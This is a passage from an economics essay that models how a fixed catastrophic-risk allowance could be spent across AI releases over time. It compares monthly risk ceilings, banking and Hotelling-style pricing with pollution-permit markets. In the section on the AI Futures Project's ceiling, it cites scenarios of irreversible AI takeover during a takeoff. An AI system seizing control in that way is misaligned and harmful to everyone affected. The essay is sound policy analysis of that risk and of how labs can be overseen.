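How long to delay a release depends on how fast its risk falls. Suppose a release has a constant benefit of 100 billion dollars and an initial risk of 0.4 points, and safety research halves the remaining risk at regular intervals. With a starting price of 183 billion dollars and a discount rate of 5 percent, the best delays are as follows.

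| Risk halves every | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 20 years | None |
| 7 years | 7.6 years |
| 5 years | 8.0 years |
| 2 years | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | 3.6 years |
| 6 months | 2.3 years |
| 3 months | 1.4 years |

Very slow safety progress gives no reason to wait, and very fast progress soon removes most of the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds the same pattern in a model without an allowance. He asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people already alive, if safety work gradually makes the launch less dangerous. The main harm of waiting in that model is that people keep dying of ordinary causes, about 170,000 a day. The delays are longest when safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

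In an earlier and even simpler model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the background risk that builds up while humanity waits. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. In the allowance problem, the discount rate takes the place of this hazard, so waiting lowers the present value of a release's benefits even in a world without other dangers.

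In Bostrom's model, a higher discount rate can favour either a later or an earlier launch. A rate of 3 percent makes later launches more attractive because it shrinks the value of the centuries of extra life that superintelligence might bring, but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, a higher rate can favour an earlier launch, since waiting postpones the improvement. The condition for delaying a release resembles this second case, because at a given shadow price a higher ρ makes waiting less attractive.

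Steady halving is a convenient assumption, and actual progress might be less regular. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two states racing to build advanced AI, assumes that each further year of safety research adds less safety than the one before. If so, a delay that is worthwhile at first will eventually stop being worthwhile. It might be worth waiting one year for a basic fix but not another three for refinements.

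The delays in the table also take the price as given, which is reasonable for one release among many. But if safety research makes all releases safer, the price falls. In the four-release example, cutting every risk by a quarter would reduce the total from 1.3 points to just under one. The planner could then approve all four releases without using up the allowance, and expected harm would be the only remaining reason to wait.

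### Models that stay in operation

So far each release has had a fixed risk. In practice, part of the risk is state hazard, which makes an early release more expensive. Suppose a model has a step hazard of 0.03 points and a state hazard of 0.02 points a year, and its developer will retire it in year 10. It uses 0.23 points if it comes out in year 0 and 0.15 if it comes out in year 4. At a starting price of 183 billion dollars per point, the early release costs 42 billion dollars in present value and the later one costs 27 billion.

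The early release also provides four more years of service. The planner should compare the value of the model's next year of operation with the price of the risk it would add that year. In year 0, the state hazard costs 0.02 × 183, or about 3.7 billion dollars a year. A model that would provide 6 billion a year in value should start now, but one that would provide only 3 billion at first, perhaps because few businesses are ready to use it, should wait. Step hazard doesn't affect the choice of date, because its present-value cost is the same whenever the model is released, but it does affect whether the release is worthwhile at all.

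The same comparison shows when to switch a model off. The model that is worth 6 billion dollars a year yields 300 billion dollars per point of state hazard. The price per point starts at 183 billion and reaches 300 billion just before the end of year 10. After that, the model is worth less than the price of the allowance it uses. Under a binding allowance, a planner may therefore have to retire models that are as useful and as safe as they were on the day of their release.

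This reasoning reverses when a new model replaces a more dangerous one. If the old model has a state hazard of 0.03 points a year and the replacement 0.01, each year of delay uses up an extra 0.02 points of the allowance. The planner then has a reason to hurry, apart from any impatience.

### Risk from progress and risk from time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extend this last point from single models to technology as a whole, asking whether faster technological progress makes a permanent catastrophe more or less likely. In the simplest version of their model, humanity passes through levels of technology in order, and each level has its own yearly hazard. The total risk at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there, so moving faster lowers it. Staying forever at any level with a positive hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

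They then consider danger that comes from progress itself, as with step hazard. Without any policy response, the hazard in this version is

hazard = constant × A^α × (speed of progress)^ζ,

where A is the level of technology and α determines whether more advanced steps are more dangerous. The exponent ζ determines the effect of speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time that the advance takes, so its total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). Take an advance that uses 0.4 points of risk over two years. If society completed it in one year, it would use 0.2 points at ζ = 0, 0.4 at ζ = 1, and 0.8 at ζ = 2.

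At ζ = 1, the date of an advance has no effect on its risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the economist Charles Jones made this assumption in earlier models, including one about AI. Under an allowance, moving a whole series of releases earlier or later therefore doesn't change how much of the total it uses. At ζ = 2, going faster adds risk. With a starting price of 183 billion dollars per point, finishing the advance in one year costs an extra 73 billion dollars. The exponent might be above one if, for example, laboratories in a hurry skip tests, or if incidents come too quickly for anyone to learn from them.

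In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They reason, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth shortens the exposure to existing dangers but adds risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. As long as existing technology poses any danger, the safest pace is above zero. Below that pace, faster progress would bring benefits sooner and use less of the risk allowance, so a planner would face no trade-off.

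As the 2024 paper makes clear, these results apply only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. If capabilities speed up but safety measures don't, total risk can rise sharply. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with calendar time. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce the chance of long-run survival from a positive value to zero. AI releases resemble this example if safety research depends mostly on how much time researchers have, but are closer to the case where everything speeds up together if researchers can learn mainly from the newest models.

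An allowance also changes what society does with any risk it saves. In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology jump forward by ten years. The jump lowers cumulative hazard by about 1.1 percentage points and raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent. Under a binding allowance, the planner would use that saving for releases that had previously missed the hurdle. The shadow price would fall and society would gain useful products, but the total risk would stay the same.

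### How much the dates matter over thirty months

The price path has little effect on timing over short periods. Gan studies a development period of up to 30 months, with 18 months at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay, and discounts the value of AI services at 3 percent a year. If a risk allowance covered the same 30 months at the same discount rate, the price of a unit of risk would rise by 7.8 percent from the first day to the last.

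With the marginal benefit A/h from the ten-year example, the first 15 months would get 51 percent of the risk. If the allowance is one percentage point, the risk taken each month falls from about 0.035 points to 0.032. A planner who ignored the rule and took the same risk every month would lose about as much as by giving up 0.02 percent of the allowance, which is far too small an amount of catastrophe risk for anyone to measure.

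The pattern is easier to see at a discount rate of 20 percent, which would suit only a very impatient decision-maker. The price rises by 65 percent over the 30 months, and 56 percent of the risk falls in the first half. Ten years at 5 percent gives the same proportions, because the shape of the path depends only on the discount rate multiplied by the length of the period.

Growth in benefits can easily outweigh discounting. In Gan's scenario, an AI laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, and the value of its services rises with the square root of the computing power that serves customers. With a constant share serving customers, that value would double every year even if the models didn't improve. If the benefit of a unit of risk grew as fast, the planner would allocate only 30 percent of the risk to the first 15 months at a discount rate of 3 percent. Over such a short period,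 the planner's forecast of benefits matters far more than the discount rate.

A falling hazard per unit of AI use also shifts use to later dates, though it doesn't always shift risk. Suppose this hazard falls by 10 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent. If the marginal benefit of AI use halves whenever use doubles, use grows by 5 percent a year, but the risk taken each year still falls by 5 percent. If demand is more responsive, with an elasticity of two, annual risk stays level, and it rises if safety improves any faster.

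Risk can also rise and then fall. In the main simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, which has no allowance, a planner balances consumption against safety from 1949 onward. The yearly hazard is now about 0.1 percent and keeps rising by 2 percent a year for roughly another 25 years. It then begins to decline because society is rich enough to give up some consumption for safety. A binding allowance would add a scarcity rent and make the planner stricter throughout, but the hazard would not necessarily peak at the start.

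### A safe substitute

Under the rule alone, the price rises for as long as the allowance lasts. A safe substitute, which provides the same benefits without using any of the allowance, would cap the price. Such a substitute might be a set of specialised tools that do the work of a more general and more dangerous model. If the substitute costs an extra 100 billion dollars for each point of risk it avoids, a planner will never pay more than 100 billion dollars for a point.

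The cap affects the price long before anyone uses the substitute. In the ten-year example with constant benefits, the price started at 79 billion dollars and ended at 130 billion. With the substitute, it has to reach 100 billion at the moment when the allowance runs out. If it were lower at that moment, the planner would gain by saving some risk for the time just after, when the alternative costs 100 billion. If some allowance were left when the price reached 100 billion, the planner would have been too strict earlier. With A at 10 billion dollars a year and ρ at 5 percent, the risk used on the way from p0 to 100 billion is

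(10/0.05) × (1/p0 − 1/100),

which must equal one point. The starting price is therefore about 67 billion, and the allowance runs out after 8.1 years. Risk spending begins at 0.15 points a year instead of 0.127.

A substitute can also help when it replaces only one release. Suppose a safe version of D in the four-release example costs 40 billion dollars more than the original. It saves 0.3 points at a cost of 133 billion dollars per point, well below the hurdle of 247 billion in year 6. The planner should choose the safe version and use the 0.3 points for C, which raises the total present value from 206 to 230 billion dollars.

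A substitute that is only partly safe doesn't cap the price. If the substitute carries a fifth of the original risk, the planner switches to it once the price reaches 125 billion dollars per point, because each 100 billion avoids only 0.8 points. The price then keeps rising because the remaining risk still uses up the allowance.

Counting on a substitute that may never arrive is dangerous, because expecting one justifies more risk today. If none had arrived after 8.1 years, the planner in the ten-year example would have no allowance left for the remaining two years, whereas a planner who had ignored the possibility of a substitute would still have 0.15 points by then.

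## A monthly risk ceiling compared with a total allowance

A risk ceiling limits each month's risk but, unlike an allowance, doesn't limit the total. Gan has worked out what the AI Futures Project's ceiling would require and cost in a hypothetical scenario.

### One percent a month for each company

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the US government to slow AI development. The government could order a temporary pause, reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, or restrict companies to older models when they automate their own research. It could also set a maximum level of risk, for example by requiring each company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. The group considers this fourth option the best in principle and among the hardest to execute.

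Outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees would judge whether it complies. They would estimate the risk of its operations over a coming period, because an assessment made after an irreversible failure would be too late. The official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates.

The 1 percent comes from a worked example about a takeoff, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that the regime could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group puts the average at roughly 1 percent per company per month.

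If three companies each run a 1 percent risk per month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 18 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.54, which is a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling roughly matches an allowance of 40 points here, but the match depends on the length of the takeoff and the number of companies. If the ceiling slowed development by a year, it would permit a cumulative hazard of 0.9, which is a 59 percent chance of catastrophe. With six companies over 18 months, the chance could reach 66 percent. The group also expects the early months to be safer than the later ones and would set the maximum above the 1 percent average, so the permitted total would be even higher.

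The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold enormously high. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. The project still thinks companies might find 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve, because capabilities would change quickly during a takeoff.

It also raises doubts about the assessors. Their assessments would have to be accurate, and existing outside reviews, such as those by the AI evaluation organisation METR, give no numerical estimates of risk. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe. A hostile government could use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the bias, whereas a breach of a compute limit is easier to demonstrate. The regime might also do little for long-run safety research, because it rewards low risk in the near term.

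An allowance would need the same assessors as a monthly ceiling. If they consistently detected only half of the hazard, an allowance of ten points would permit 19 points of actual risk.

### How Gan models the ceiling

Gan turns the worked example into a model of a lab that divides its computing power, or compute, among three uses. At full speed, 50 percent goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

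Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

φ(F) × (compute for capability research)^0.5,

where φ(F) is the research productivity of the current model. The final model does research ten times as fast as the first one with the same compute. Over 18 months, compute also grows eightfold, so research speeds up 28-fold in total and the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

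Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces the hazards of all later models. At the usual 5 percent share of compute, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so if the lab moved all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual share, learning would be only 2.7 times as fast.

The hazard rate combines state hazard and step hazard:

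hazard per month = [state hazard + (step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

At full speed, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, even with the knowledge gained along the way. One month at the final rate would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

The regulator promises to cap catastrophic risk at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up with a country that stopped development. A lab at full speed exceeds this monthly cap from month 13.1 onward.

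The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. If research were as productive as Gan assumes in the main scenario, a lab that put all its compute into safety would need 17.2 months to reduce the hazard to the ceiling. At most 30 months are available, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. No policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 0.57 times the assumed value (17.2/30).

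Above that bound, success isn't guaranteed, because the lab also has to develop the models. Gan therefore constructs a policy that covers both safety research and development. The lab does only safety research for a year. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. This policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, it is not known whether any policy works.

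These figures come from combining the AI Futures Project's example with further assumptions about compute and research. Gan calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates".

### Risk and cost

Gan measures loss by the services customers go without over five years, compared with full speed. The table shows policies of the same type, all at the assumed productivity. The 44 percent in the second row follows from Gan's equations, and the other figures are published results.

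| Policy | Safety-only months at the start | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| Short safety period, then usual safety share | 3.7 | 44% | 1.0% |
| Cheapest policy of this type that meets the ceiling | 7.5 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Year of safety research, then all spare compute to safety | 12 | 2% | 13% |

The last policy is also the only one that works down to a productivity of 0.69, where it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Under it, customers receive nothing for 30 months, but the loss over five years is only 13 percent because compute keeps growing and most of the value therefore comes near the end.

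Comparing the rows gives a rough price for a smaller allowance. Going from 75 to 44 percent costs about 0.03 percent of five-year services per percentage point. Going from 44 to 8 percent costs 0.09 percent per point, and going from 8 to 2 percent costs 1.5 percent per point. The first reductions are cheap and the last are expensive, as one would expect of a shadow price. (The policies aren't necessarily the cheapest way to reach each total, so the true prices could be lower. The cost also ignores the services that a catastrophe would end.)

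Many different schedules can satisfy the ceiling. Gan also simulates a lab that runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows just enough to stay there. It meets the same ceiling and deadline, but the chance of catastrophe is 64.5 percent because the lab slows down too late. With the usual safety share, an extra month at the start of the takeoff reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, because the knowledge gained makes all later development safer. From month 15.9, an extra month increases cumulative hazard, because the models in use are already dangerous and little development remains to benefit from what the lab learns.

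Rules that fix the use of compute can leave less risk for the same year of delay. In the main scenario, reserving compute for customers and safety research leaves about a 16 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing capability research early and giving the freed compute to safety research leaves about 20 percent. The dates are certain under these rules and the risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, whereas under a ceiling mainly the delay varies. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, a lab that complied with the ceiling only by slowing down would need 25 months of delay. If the danger at full speed were still 75 percent, the ceiling would raise the total risk to 82 percent, because the lab would run dangerous models for longer.

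The ceiling guarantees only that risk stays below a level higher than in any of these outcomes. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance under development at full speed. If a regulator replaced the ceiling with an allowance of the same total, companies could develop at full speed without using it up, so the allowance would have to be smaller to restrict them.

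Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the probability of catastrophe directly, but would face the same problem with the deadline. Under the scenario's assumptions, cumulative hazard at full speed would be about 5.5 with no safety knowledge. Half of this is step hazard, which only safety knowledge can reduce, and a lab can acquire only a limited amount of it in 30 months. Productivity would have to be at least 0.46 of the assumed value for an allowance of ten points, and at least 0.79 for one point. Meeting these minimums wouldn't guarantee success.

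*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, reverses the allowance problem by having the regulator fix the services that customers may lose and minimise the total risk. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger at full speed is lower. The best plans include more safety research early on, relative to the compute that customers get. When the limit applies to total risk, later risk affects decisions from the first day.

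### A separate price for each month

Under a monthly ceiling, the shadow price of risk is the benefit of being allowed slightly more risk in a given month. For a lab at full speed in Gan's scenario, this price is zero for the first 13 months because the lab takes less risk than the ceiling allows. It becomes positive once the ceiling binds. Since the lab can't save unused risk for later months, the price need not rise at the discount rate, or at all. If demand for new models fell for a few months, the price could return to zero.

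The months can still affect each other through safety knowledge. A lab that expects the ceiling to bind next year has a reason to do more safety research now, which is why learning first works so well in Gan's model. But this depends on the lab planning ahead, because the ceiling has a shadow price of zero while it is slack.

A variation on the earlier ten-year example shows how a ceiling differs from an allowance. The marginal benefit of risk is again A/h, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A is 10 billion dollars a year for the first five years and 15 billion afterwards, because better models become available. With a ceiling equivalent to 0.1 percentage points a year, total risk over ten years is one point. The shadow price is 100 billion dollars per point until the end of year 5 and then jumps to 150 billion. Under an allowance of one point, the price would rise smoothly from 96 to 158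 billion.

A point saved just before the jump at the end of year 5 would be worth 50 percent more just after it, but the ceiling doesn't allow society to save it.

### How banking links the months

Banking lets companies keep unused permission for later. Economists have studied it mainly for pollution permits, where companies can usually save permits but not borrow from future years. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, analysed such a system for sulphur dioxide from US power stations. Each year, the regulator issues a number of permits, and companies minimise the discounted cost of cutting their emissions. Their costs are lowest when

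next year's price = (1 + r) × (this year's price − λ),

where r is the interest rate and λ is the value of being able to borrow a permit from the future. While companies hold a bank, they have no wish to borrow, so λ is zero and the price rises at the interest rate, as in Hotelling's rule. If they use up all their permits and would like more, λ is positive and the price rises more slowly. It can also stay level or fall. With interest at 5 percent and a price of 100 dollars in both years, for example, λ is 4.76 dollars.

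Companies start to save only if the price would otherwise rise faster than the interest rate. In Schennach's case, the reason was a planned cut in the number of permits. For AI, the reason could be a stricter future ceiling or a rapid rise in the value of models.

The ten-year example has such an increase. If companies may bank but not borrow, the price per point changes as follows, in billions of dollars.

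| | Start | Just before the better models | Just after | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling without banking | 100 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Ceiling with banking | 100 | 123 | 123 | 150 |
| Total allowance | 96 | 123 | 123 | 158 |

With banking, the price stays at 100 billion for about the first ten months. Companies then begin to save, and the price rises at 5 percent a year until it reaches 150 billion late in year 9, when the bank is empty. The risk taken each year falls from 0.1 points to 0.081 before the better models arrive, then jumps to 0.122.

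Without banking, the ceiling loses about 0.5 billion dollars in present value compared with the allowance. Banking recovers nearly all of that, so the right to borrow is worth very little here. If benefits were constant, however, nobody would bank, because the price without banking would be level and companies would rather take risk early than save it. The ceiling would then cost slightly more than the allowance, whether or not banking was allowed.

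Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, explain that many timetables for issuing permits lead to the same prices, as long as the total is the same and companies always have enough permits for what they want to emit. A regulator could therefore release an AI allowance in instalments to stop companies from using all of it in the first year. This would add no cost if each instalment arrived before it was needed under the best schedule.

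Most permit systems check compliance once a year or less often. Hasegawa and Salant point out that this effectively lets companies borrow between checks, even where the rules forbid it. An AI company could then take a large risk in January and promise to make up for it by December, but it could never do so if a catastrophe happened in February.

### Saving risk for the most dangerous months

In Gan's scenario, banking would let a lab do most of what the ceiling is meant to prevent. By month 13.1, a lab at full speed has used a cumulative hazard of about 0.20, while the ceiling would have allowed 0.64. The remaining 0.44 expires unless the lab can bank it, in which case Gan's equations imply that the lab could continue at full speed until month 17.3, when the hazard reaches 0.49 a month, ten times the ceiling. By then the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 57 percent.

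The lab would then have no bank left and a model with a state hazard of 0.24 a month, five times the ceiling. To comply, it would have to take the model out of use, not just stop development. A regulator who wanted to allow banking would have to lower the ceiling first, because labs would take more risk if they could save unused allowance that would otherwise expire.

For a given total, however, moving risk between months does not change the probability of catastrophe. Concentrating the risk still matters, because a month with a hazard of 0.49 leaves little time to notice a warning sign and react. If the assessors have underestimated the danger, most of the damage could also happen before they correct the mistake.

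Banking permits is more dangerous if the regulator limits something easier to measure than risk, such as months of full-speed capability research. The hazard per month is about 250 times as high at the end of Gan's takeoff as at the start, so a company that saved a one-month permit from the first month for the last would multiply the risk taken under that permit by about 250 while complying fully.

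Air pollution regulators had a similar concern. Nitrogen oxides help to form ozone, which is worst in hot summers. According to the EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004), people worried that power companies would want to use their saved permits in those summers, when demand for electricity is also high. The programme for the north-eastern United States therefore discounted saved permits when the total saved exceeded 10 percent of the seasonal limit. Companies could then use only part of their savings at one permit per tonne, and needed two permits per tonne for the rest. In the EPA's example, companies have saved 35,000 permits in total under a limit of 300,000, and a company with 1,000 of them can cover 930 tonnes.

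A similar rule would help only a little in Gan's scenario. If the regulator compared the bank with 10 percent of a year's permitted hazard, the saved 0.44 would cover only 0.25. The lab would run out in month 16.7 instead of 17.3, and the hazard would be 0.28 a month, still almost six times the ceiling, instead of 0.49.

A regulator can also change the exchange rate in the other direction, to reward saving. Hasegawa and Salant describe a proposal by Catherine Kling and Jonathan Rubin for pollution that does harm when it is released. Hotelling's price path encourages too much of this pollution early on. If saved permits earned interest, so that one permit became 1.05 a year later, companies would be willing to hold them at a constant price. *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions* (Leiby and Rubin, 2001) shows that the regulator needs to get both the total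 and the exchange rate right.

This applies to AI because the full price of a unit of risk includes expected harm. In the earlier example with survival, that price should grow at only 2 percent a year. Companies that ignored the harm to others but expected to lose their own profits in a catastrophe would save points only for a return of 6 percent a year, 5 percent for discounting plus 1 percent for the hazard. The regulator could make up the difference by adding 4 percent a year to saved points. Because the number of saved points would grow, it would have to issue fewer at the start to keep the same total.

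### Competition between companies

One practical advantage of a monthly ceiling for each company is that a company's unused risk expires, whereas its rivals could use it under a shared allowance.

AI companies already have too little reason to be cautious. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs competing for commercial leadership, in which each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. Each lab also races harder when there are more of them, provided that the industry's hazard does not depend on the number of labs when all of them devote the same share of compute to research. Current policy does not limit this race, since the White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but not speed limits. A regulator could keep companies from rushing to use a shared allowance by dividing it among them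 in advance. It would then have to reserve part of the allowance for new companies, whereas a ceiling per company lets each newcomer add to the total risk allowed.

The two limits can also work together, with the allowance bounding the total and the ceiling the pace. The condition for the best schedule is then

∂U/∂h = p0 e^(ρt) + μ(t),

where μ(t) is the shadow price of the ceiling at time t. It is zero unless the planner would otherwise exceed the ceiling. In the ten-year example, an allowance of one point combined with a ceiling of 0.11 points a year would bind on both counts from the end of year 5 until early in year 8. Just after the better models arrive, a point would cost 136 billion dollars, of which 121 billion would come from the allowance and 15 billion from the ceiling.

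## How the rule has fared in mineral and emission markets

Economists have tested Hotelling's rule on minerals, timber and pollution permits. Mineral prices have the longest record, going back to 1870. Permits are more like a risk allowance, because a government decides how many there are and nobody can discover more.

### How a mineral can get cheaper while its rent rises

Most minerals have not become steadily more expensive. Livernois's survey of the empirical research starts with a 1963 study in which Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse found no upward trend in real mineral prices between 1870 and 1957, although extraction was speeding up throughout.

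This doesn't refute the rule, which applies to the rent and not directly to the price. The barrel of oil in the earlier example sold for 70 dollars, cost 20 to pump and left a rent of 50. Suppose a better pump lowers the cost to 15 dollars within a year. The rent rises by 5 percent to 52.50, as the rule requires, and the price falls to 67.50.

Discoveries lower the rent. If a large new field cuts it from 50 dollars to 35 and it then grows at 5 percent a year, it reaches only 57 dollars after ten years. Experts have often underestimated how much oil was left. In 1987, the US Geological Survey estimated at most a 5 percent chance that 222 billion barrels or more remained to be discovered and developed. Livernois notes that the world pumped 478 billion barrels over the next two decades and still had proved reserves of more than 1,000 billion.

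Costs also tend to rise, because companies use up the best deposits first. One study in Livernois's survey estimates that the cost of finding natural gas rose by 2.7 percent a year, but would have risen by about 22 percent a year without new techniques. Another study, of several minerals between 1970 and 2004, could not reject the hypothesis that the effects of better technology and poorer deposits cancelled out exactly.

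In 1982, Margaret Slade tried to combine these forces in one model. She examined eleven metals and fuels from 1870 to 1978 and found that many of their prices had fallen until the 1960s and then risen. In her model, technical progress lowers the price at first, until rising rents and poorer deposits push it up again. Livernois describes later studies of the same minerals that used more years of data. Peter Berck and Michael Roberts found that most of the prices did not return to a stable trend after a shock, so a past U-shape was no basis for a forecast. A 2006 study allowed for sudden breaks and found trends between them, more of them falling than rising. Between 2001 and 2007, real copper prices rose by 26 percent a year and oil prices by 16 percent, much faster than Hotelling's rule can explain.

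Prices would be weak evidence even if costs never changed. Robert Cairns estimated that scarcity rent made up at most 5 percent of the value of Canadian nickel in the 1970s, when known reserves were about 70 times annual extraction. If a rent of that size grows at 5 percent a year and all other costs stay the same, the price of nickel rises by about a quarter of one percent a year. No statistical test could detect that among the ordinary price swings of a metal market. Rob Hart and Daniel Spiro, in a 2011 article that Giberson cites in *Hotelling Takedown*, also question the common assumption among economists that scarcity rents are a large part of oil and coal prices.

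### Tests on the rent itself

A direct test of the rule needs data on rents over time, which mining companies rarely reveal. *A Test of the Theory of Exhaustible Resources* (Halvorsen and Smith, 1991) explains that the company that mines the ore usually also processes it, so there is no sale price to observe. The paper therefore estimates how the costs of Canadian metal mining companies depended on the amount of ore they used, and calculates the ore's shadow price from that. According to Livernois, the resulting series strongly contradicted the rule.

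Tests on individual mines also failed to support the rule. Scott Farrow used confidential monthly data from one underground mine for 1975 to 1981. Under the rule, the estimated rent should have grown at the interest rate the company was using, but Farrow's estimates of that rate were repeatedly negative. Denise Young reached a similar conclusion about fourteen Canadian copper mines. Both studies relied on cost estimates to calculate rent, so the rejections could reflect errors in those estimates rather than a failure of the rule.

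In 1997, Slade and Henry Thille used Young's copper-mine data to test a version of the rule that allows for risk. Owners of ore can lose money if the copper price falls, and they demand a higher return for this risk if copper tends to fall together with their other investments. The adjusted rule fitted the data better, and the test no longer rejected it. Slade and Thille warned against reading this as confirmation, because their test had little power to reject a false rule.

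The most favourable result comes from old-growth timber. In the Pacific Northwest of the United States, logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut forests several hundred years old, which for practical purposes don't grow back. The winning bid is a fairly direct measure of the rent, because it is what a company will pay for an uncut tree. Livernois, with Thille and Xianqiang Zhang, used these bids to obtain a believable implied interest rate of 8.6 percent. Again the test had little power, because the bids fluctuated a lot. But unlike with minerals, researchers could observe the rent, and expectations about how much forest remained probably changed little over the period.

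The second advantage may explain many of the failures elsewhere. Joseph Swierzbinski and Robert Mendelsohn showed that even when owners always expect the rent to rise at the interest rate, the actual rent can behave differently, because news about the deposit keeps changing their estimates. A test on past rents then fails even though every owner followed the rule.

### What a barrel in the ground is worth

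Merton Miller and Charles Upton found a way to test the rule without waiting for rents to change. If the rent grows at the interest rate, a barrel has the same present value no matter when its owner sells it. A reserve should therefore be worth today's rent per barrel times the number of barrels, so 100 million barrels at a rent of 50 dollars each should be worth 5 billion dollars. They called this the Hotelling Valuation Principle.

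Miller and Upton inferred the value of reserves from the share prices of American oil and gas companies, after subtracting the companies' other assets and debts. Under Hotelling's rule, each additional dollar of rent should raise the value of a barrel in the ground by one dollar. Their first study, in 1985, found an increase of about 90 cents, which was statistically indistinguishable from a dollar. Economists often cite this result as the rule's greatest empirical success. When Miller and Upton repeated the study with newer data that same year, they found an increase of 50 cents.

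Reserves have tended to sell for less than the Hotelling valuation principle predicts, which is the full current rent. Adelman and Watkins (1992), in *Reserve asset values and the "hotelling valuation principle"*, examined recent sales of Canadian oil and gas reserves and strongly rejected the principle. Livernois reports that Adelman found values of around half the rent in several studies, which matches a rule of thumb in the oil industry. For gold, the figure was about 70%.

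Part of the shortfall seems to come from the physics of oil wells. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling under Pressure*, found that from 1990 to 2007 production from existing wells in Texas did not respond to oil prices, while drilling responded strongly. Reservoir pressure limits how fast oil can flow from a well, and the pressure drops as the oil comes out. Pathe (2014), in a summary of the research titled *Think you know how oil prices work?*, gives the winter of 1998–99 as an example. Oil was very cheap, and futures markets implied that its price would rise faster than the interest rate. An owner in Hotelling's model would have stopped pumping and sold later. Texan owners kept their wells running because they could not have recovered all the oil they held back when the price was best, only gradually over the remaining life of the well.

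Anderson and colleagues therefore apply the rule to the decision to drill. The owner chooses when to start a well by comparing revenue net of drilling costs at different dates, and after that the well's pressure determines its output. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that define the model, is similar because anyone can then copy and run it, and the company can't later reduce the model's state hazard, however high the shadow price of risk becomes. A planner has to attribute all of that future hazard to the decision to publish. But a company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, and the risk this saves is immediately available for other uses.

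CNRS News' *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics* reports that two historians of economics conclude the rule performs badly for energy and minerals because Hotelling did not design it for them. Livernois thinks scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far, but he finds nothing in the price record that is inconsistent with the rule. This is weak support, since a rule that allows for discoveries, new techniques and market power is consistent with almost any price.

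These failures matter less for a planner than for an investor, because the best use of a fixed total doesn't depend on how mining companies behave. Cairns says that mining companies make no effort to account for scarcity rent when deciding how much to produce. The mineral record suggests that companies left to themselves would not follow the path.

### Sulphur dioxide permits

The US Acid Rain Program, whose banking rules Schennach analysed, began in 1995 and gave power companies a fixed number of tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide emissions. Ellerman and Montero point out in *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading* that the program is a simpler test of Hotelling's rule than mining is. An allowance costs nothing to extract, so its entire price is scarcity rent, and the law sets the total number of allowances.

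From 1995 to 1999 the programme covered only large, dirty generating units, which had to cut their emissions by about 1.5 million tons a year. From 2000 it covered nearly all fossil-fuel units, and the required cut rose to more than 6 million tons. Companies had a strong reason to bank allowances, because on Ellerman and Montero's cost assumptions, the price without banking would have jumped from about 55 dollars a ton to about 180 at the start of 2000.

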